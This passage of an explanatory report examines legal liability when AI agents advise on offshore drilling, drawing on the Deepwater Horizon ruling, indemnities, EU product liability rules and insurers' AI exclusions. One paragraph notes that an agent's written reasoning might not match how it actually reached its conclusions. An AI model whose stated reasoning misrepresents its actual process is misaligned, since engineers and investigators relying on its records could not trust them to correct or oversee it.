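Transocean's own record of the well was lost with the rig because the company didn't transmit it to shore, and its employees who had been at the controls were dead. Much of what the court knew came from Halliburton's sensor data, which BP's engineers in Houston could watch live.

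The most damaging evidence was the notes BP's own investigators took when they interviewed Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer in Houston, in July 2010. Don Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, had phoned Hafle at 8:52 p.m., and neither man testified at the trial. According to the notes, Hafle told Vidrine that a properly arranged test couldn't show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. The call ended at 9:02, leaving 36 minutes to close the well before the oil and gas passed the blowout preventer, but neither man stopped the work.

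BP left the call out of its published investigation and said its team had found no evidence that people on the rig had consulted anyone else about the pressure. The court called this statement "patently false" and inferred that the investigators had omitted the call to avoid more blame.

The court also made allowances for hindsight. Between 9:01 and 9:08, the pressure on the drill pipe rose by 100 pounds per square inch (psi) when it should have been falling. The court decided that a well-trained person watching numbers scroll across a screen could reasonably have missed this. Over the next six minutes, the pressure rose by another 246 psi with the pumps off. The court found that Transocean's crew and Halliburton's monitor should have noticed this second rise and investigated.

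The court assigned BP 67 percent of the fault, Transocean 30 percent and Halliburton 3 percent. BP had the final say on the test, could call on engineers ashore, and had more time to think than a crew facing an emergency. Transocean's failures included closing the well too late and poorly maintaining the blowout preventer. Halliburton missed the second pressure rise. The court called BP's conduct reckless and the other two companies' conduct negligent. In November 2014, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana refused BP's request to amend the findings.

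### If an agent had interpreted the test

If an agent had interpreted the test and sent its activity record ashore as it worked, investigators would have had both pressure readings with their times, the agent's explanation, and the name of whoever accepted it. They could also have given the agent the same readings 100 times to see how often it judged the test a pass.

The record might also have settled who thought of the bladder effect. Some evidence pointed to a Transocean supervisor who died in the explosion, but the court concluded that the idea more likely came from one of BP's well site leaders. It had to infer this from an email, interview notes and a trainee's testimony. But an agent's record wouldn't have included the phone call to Houston or the discussion on the rig unless someone had typed them in, and the agent's written reasoning might not have matched how it actually reached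 its conclusions.

An AI agent's explanation would probably not have excused the people who accepted it. The court found that BP's well site leaders knew enough to reject the bladder effect, and that BP was no less culpable if a contractor's employee had suggested it. An engineer who accepts an equally implausible explanation from software would face the same argument. A fixed rule that counted the test as failed unless both gauges stayed at zero would have given the right answer without any explanation.

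Sending records ashore also changes what a court can expect of the engineers there. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana pointed out that Hafle could have looked at the live data on his desk computer. If an operator streams an agent's warnings to an engineer who covers three times as many rigs as before, a claimant will ask why the engineer didn't act on them. The operator may have to defend the workload as well as the decision.

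### Carelessness, and liability without it

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm. In the Deepwater Horizon case, a party's carelessness had to be a substantial factor in causing the accident.

In the mud-weight example, a claimant could use the density calculation to argue that a careful engineer would have refused the recommendation. Proving that the developer was careless is harder, because the claimant needs to know how the developer tested the agent. If the well would have blown out at any mud weight, the bad recommendation didn't cause the accident.

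Under the US Oil Pollution Act, the company that holds an offshore lease must pay to clean up a spill from its well and for much of the damage, even if it did nothing wrong. The Act caps the damages, at $75 million in 2010, though BP had waived the cap. The cap doesn't apply if the company or its contractor caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule, so the company could lose it if an agent's mud weight broke the required half-pound safety margin and caused a spill. Norway's Petroleum Act also makes licence holders liable for pollution regardless of fault, and generally protects their contractors and equipment suppliers from such claims.

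Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, depend more on who made the decision. The court thought BP's conduct deserved them but was bound by a regional rule that requires reckless conduct to come from company policy or involve a senior policy-maker. Vidrine and Hafle weren't policy-makers. If executives decided that an AI agent would interpret every pressure test, a claimant could argue that its mistakes came from company policy.

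### Why the company at fault may not pay

Drilling contracts often move the cost of an accident away from the company that caused it. Under a common arrangement called knock-for-knock, the operator and its contractors each cover injuries to their own employees and damage to their own property, regardless of fault. The operator usually also covers pollution from the well. These promises to cover another company's losses, called indemnities, let each company insure what it knows best and avoid suing the others after every accident.

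The court enforced the indemnities that BP had given Transocean and Halliburton. If outsiders had won $1 billion for pollution from the well, BP's share by fault would have been $670 million, Transocean's $300 million and Halliburton's $30 million, but BP would have had to pay all of it under the contracts. However, in 2012 the court had ruled that BP's indemnity to Transocean didn't cover punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. States including Louisiana and Texas also restrict some indemnities for injuries.

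Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and exclude indirect losses such as lost production. Suppose an operator pays $400,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent's mistake jams the pipe for 10 days at $1 million a day. Under such a cap, the operator recovers at most 4 percent of its $10 million loss. If a drilling contractor supplies the same agent as part of its service, the indemnities in the drilling contract may apply instead. An operator should therefore check which contract governs the software before relying on either.

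### Is a company bound by its agent's purchase?

A company is usually bound by an order its AI agent places. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. In the earlier example, an agent ordered L80 casing for a well that needed stronger casing. An order for L80 at a normal price looks ordinary, so the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the operator would probably have to pay.

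The operator would have a better case if the supplier knew about the mistake. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The losing side argued that the price was an obvious mistake. The court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, found no sign that he had set out to exploit a mistake, and upheld the trades. That test is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because nobody wrote a rule setting the price it would accept.

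Companies also can't easily avoid responsibility for their software's statements to others. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, describes how Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was small and concerned misleading information, not a purchase, so the case isn't a strong precedent for a casing contract.

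An internal spending limit may not protect the operator from a supplier who doesn't know about it. The operator can tell its suppliers in writing that it isn't bound by an order above a certain value, or by any change to the grade of steel, until a named person confirms it.

### What an injured driller can demand in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update after that date may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

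A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a kick alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software it still controls, including an update, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

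Suppose a kick injures a driller and no alarm sounds. Once the driller presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists technical documentation, design records, test materials and monitoring data as examples. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when an activity record runs to thousands of pages.

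The court must presume that the alarm was defective in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The driller shows that the alarm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The driller shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal or foreseeable use.

If the alarm was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. An opaque model may leave the driller unable to prove the case even with full disclosure. If the technical difficulty is excessive, the court must presume any defect or causal link that the driller shows is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log that shows the alarm sounding on time.

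An operator that has lost a well can't use these rules, because only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. An insurer that has compensated the driller may be able to take over the driller's claim, but it couldn't claim for the well.

| | Injured driller | Operator that lost a well |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under the directive | Yes, for death or injury | No |
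| What the claimant must prove | A defect, an injury and a causal link, with help from presumptions | Usually a breach of contract or negligence |
| Access to the vendor's evidence | Disclosure under the directive | Audit rights in the contract and ordinary court rules |
| Vendor's liability cap | Doesn't limit the claim | Usually limits the claim |
| An engineer approved the bad advice | Doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the driller | May reduce what the operator recovers |

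An operator can also be the defendant. A company counts as the manufacturer of software if it develops the software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies another company's software and puts it into service. Retraining a vendor's agent on the operator's own wells might count as a substantial modification if it created a new risk. The right to claim normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, and many casing problems appear later than that.

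In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people and companies bring claims based on fault. It would have been more relevant to the operator, although its right to evidence covered only high-risk systems, which most drilling agents probably aren't. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so each country's own law still governs claims based on fault.

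### Which countries are ready

EU countries must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. This autumn, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany has since finished. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so a driller in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national rules for now.

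Germany's new Product Liability Act lets courts order third parties, including suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, as well as the defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a driller sued an agent's vendor, the court might order the developer of the underlying language model, or the operator, to hand over records. Third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. For sensitive material such as source code and training data, the court can appoint an expert and at first let only the other side's lawyers see it.

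Norway may also adopt the directive through the European Economic Area agreement, but its offshore rigs might fall outside both the directive and the AI Act. The directive doesn't bind Britain, but Britain's Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI should also count as products there. Its final report isn't expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

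### What insurers now exclude

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for most US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Two of the three exclusion forms remove cover for injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

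The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent that recommends a mud weight clearly fits, but fixed-rule software doesn't because it isn't trained on data. A machine-learning kick alarm is harder to classify, since an insurer could argue that a warning is a response. National Law Review's *Client Alert* explains that the main form also excludes harm "attributable to" generative AI. An insurer might therefore refuse a claim even if an engineer approved the agent's advice.

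Insurers can file an exclusion without using it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply the exclusions when policies came up for renewal. Childress (2026), in *"A-Eye" On Coverage*, argues that many existing policies still cover losses involving AI. Operators also usually insure the cost of regaining control of a well under a separate policy, which these exclusions don't change.

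The exclusions could still undermine the indemnities in drilling contracts. A contractor that promises to cover its injured workers normally relies on insurance to do so. If its insurer excludes AI, the contractor still owes the money but may not have it. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* advises builders to check their contracts for this problem, and operators could do the same with their drilling contractors.

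Companies can also buy AI-specific insurance, but Bloomberg Law warns that some policies exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. An operator with an opaque model should ask the insurer what counts as an explanation. The insurer might accept a SHAP chart, which is easy to provide but shows little about the risk, or it might require a complete account of why a language model chose a value such as 12.5, which nobody can give.

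### Do good records pay?

Companies that keep good records should in theory fare better on liability, because they can prove what they did. The Deepwater Horizon case partly supports this. BP's investigators had recorded Vidrine as saying that the Transocean crew joked about his concern over the pressure. The court gave this account little weight because witnesses and the well data showed the crew working seriously on the problem. The data also showed that the crew reacted promptly to a pressure spike at 9:17, which helped persuade the court that Transocean had been negligent but not reckless.

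The same case also shows that a company's own records can increase its liability. BP's interview notes showed that its engineer had recognized the problem in time, which was central to the finding that BP had been reckless. That finding raised the maximum civil penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. For the 3.19 million barrels the court later counted, the maximum rose from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion, although BP eventually settled for $5.5 billion.

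Agents produce far more of this kind of evidence. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), a press release about a paper it wrote with the law firm Reed Smith, warns that AI makes a company's internal safety analysis much easier for opponents to find and trace. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not protect a set of AI chats, though the judge's reasoning left room to protect work that a lawyer directs. Haven Safety AI and Reed Smith therefore suggest keeping routine safety work separate from investigations led by lawyers. Too strict a separation could keep the lessons of an accident from the engineers who need them. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that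 records that become public in one country can also support claims in another.

US companies must preserve relevant electronic records once they can foresee a lawsuit. If a company deliberately destroys them to keep them from the other side, the court can presume that they were unfavourable to the company. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Halliburton destroyed computer simulations of its cement. The court called its conduct egregious but assigned no fault for the cement, because it found that the cement's instability hadn't caused the blowout. Halliburton separately pleaded guilty to destroying evidence and paid a $200,000 fine, a weak deterrent for a company of that size.

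A vendor that logged nothing may avoid the EU's presumption, which applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence it has, but would struggle to rebut the other presumptions. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, told a German parliamentary hearing that the new rules also give defendants a reason to show evidence early and deter hopeless lawsuits, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Only a vendor that has kept the evidence can benefit from this.

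The incentive to keep records is therefore strongest for a vendor that an injured worker can sue in the EU. It is weaker for a contractor whose losses the operator has agreed to cover, and for a vendor whose contract limits an operator's claim to a year's fees. Liability alone won't make those companies log an agent's work, so operators need to demand records in their contracts and regulators may need to require them.

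Keeping partial records can be worse than keeping all of them or none. Suppose a driller ignored a kick alarm shortly before a blowout. If the company kept only that night's log, the driller would appear to have dismissed an obvious warning. The full log might show that 10 of every 11 alarms were false, making the driller's mistake easier to understand. It would also show how long the company had known about the false alarms without fixing them.
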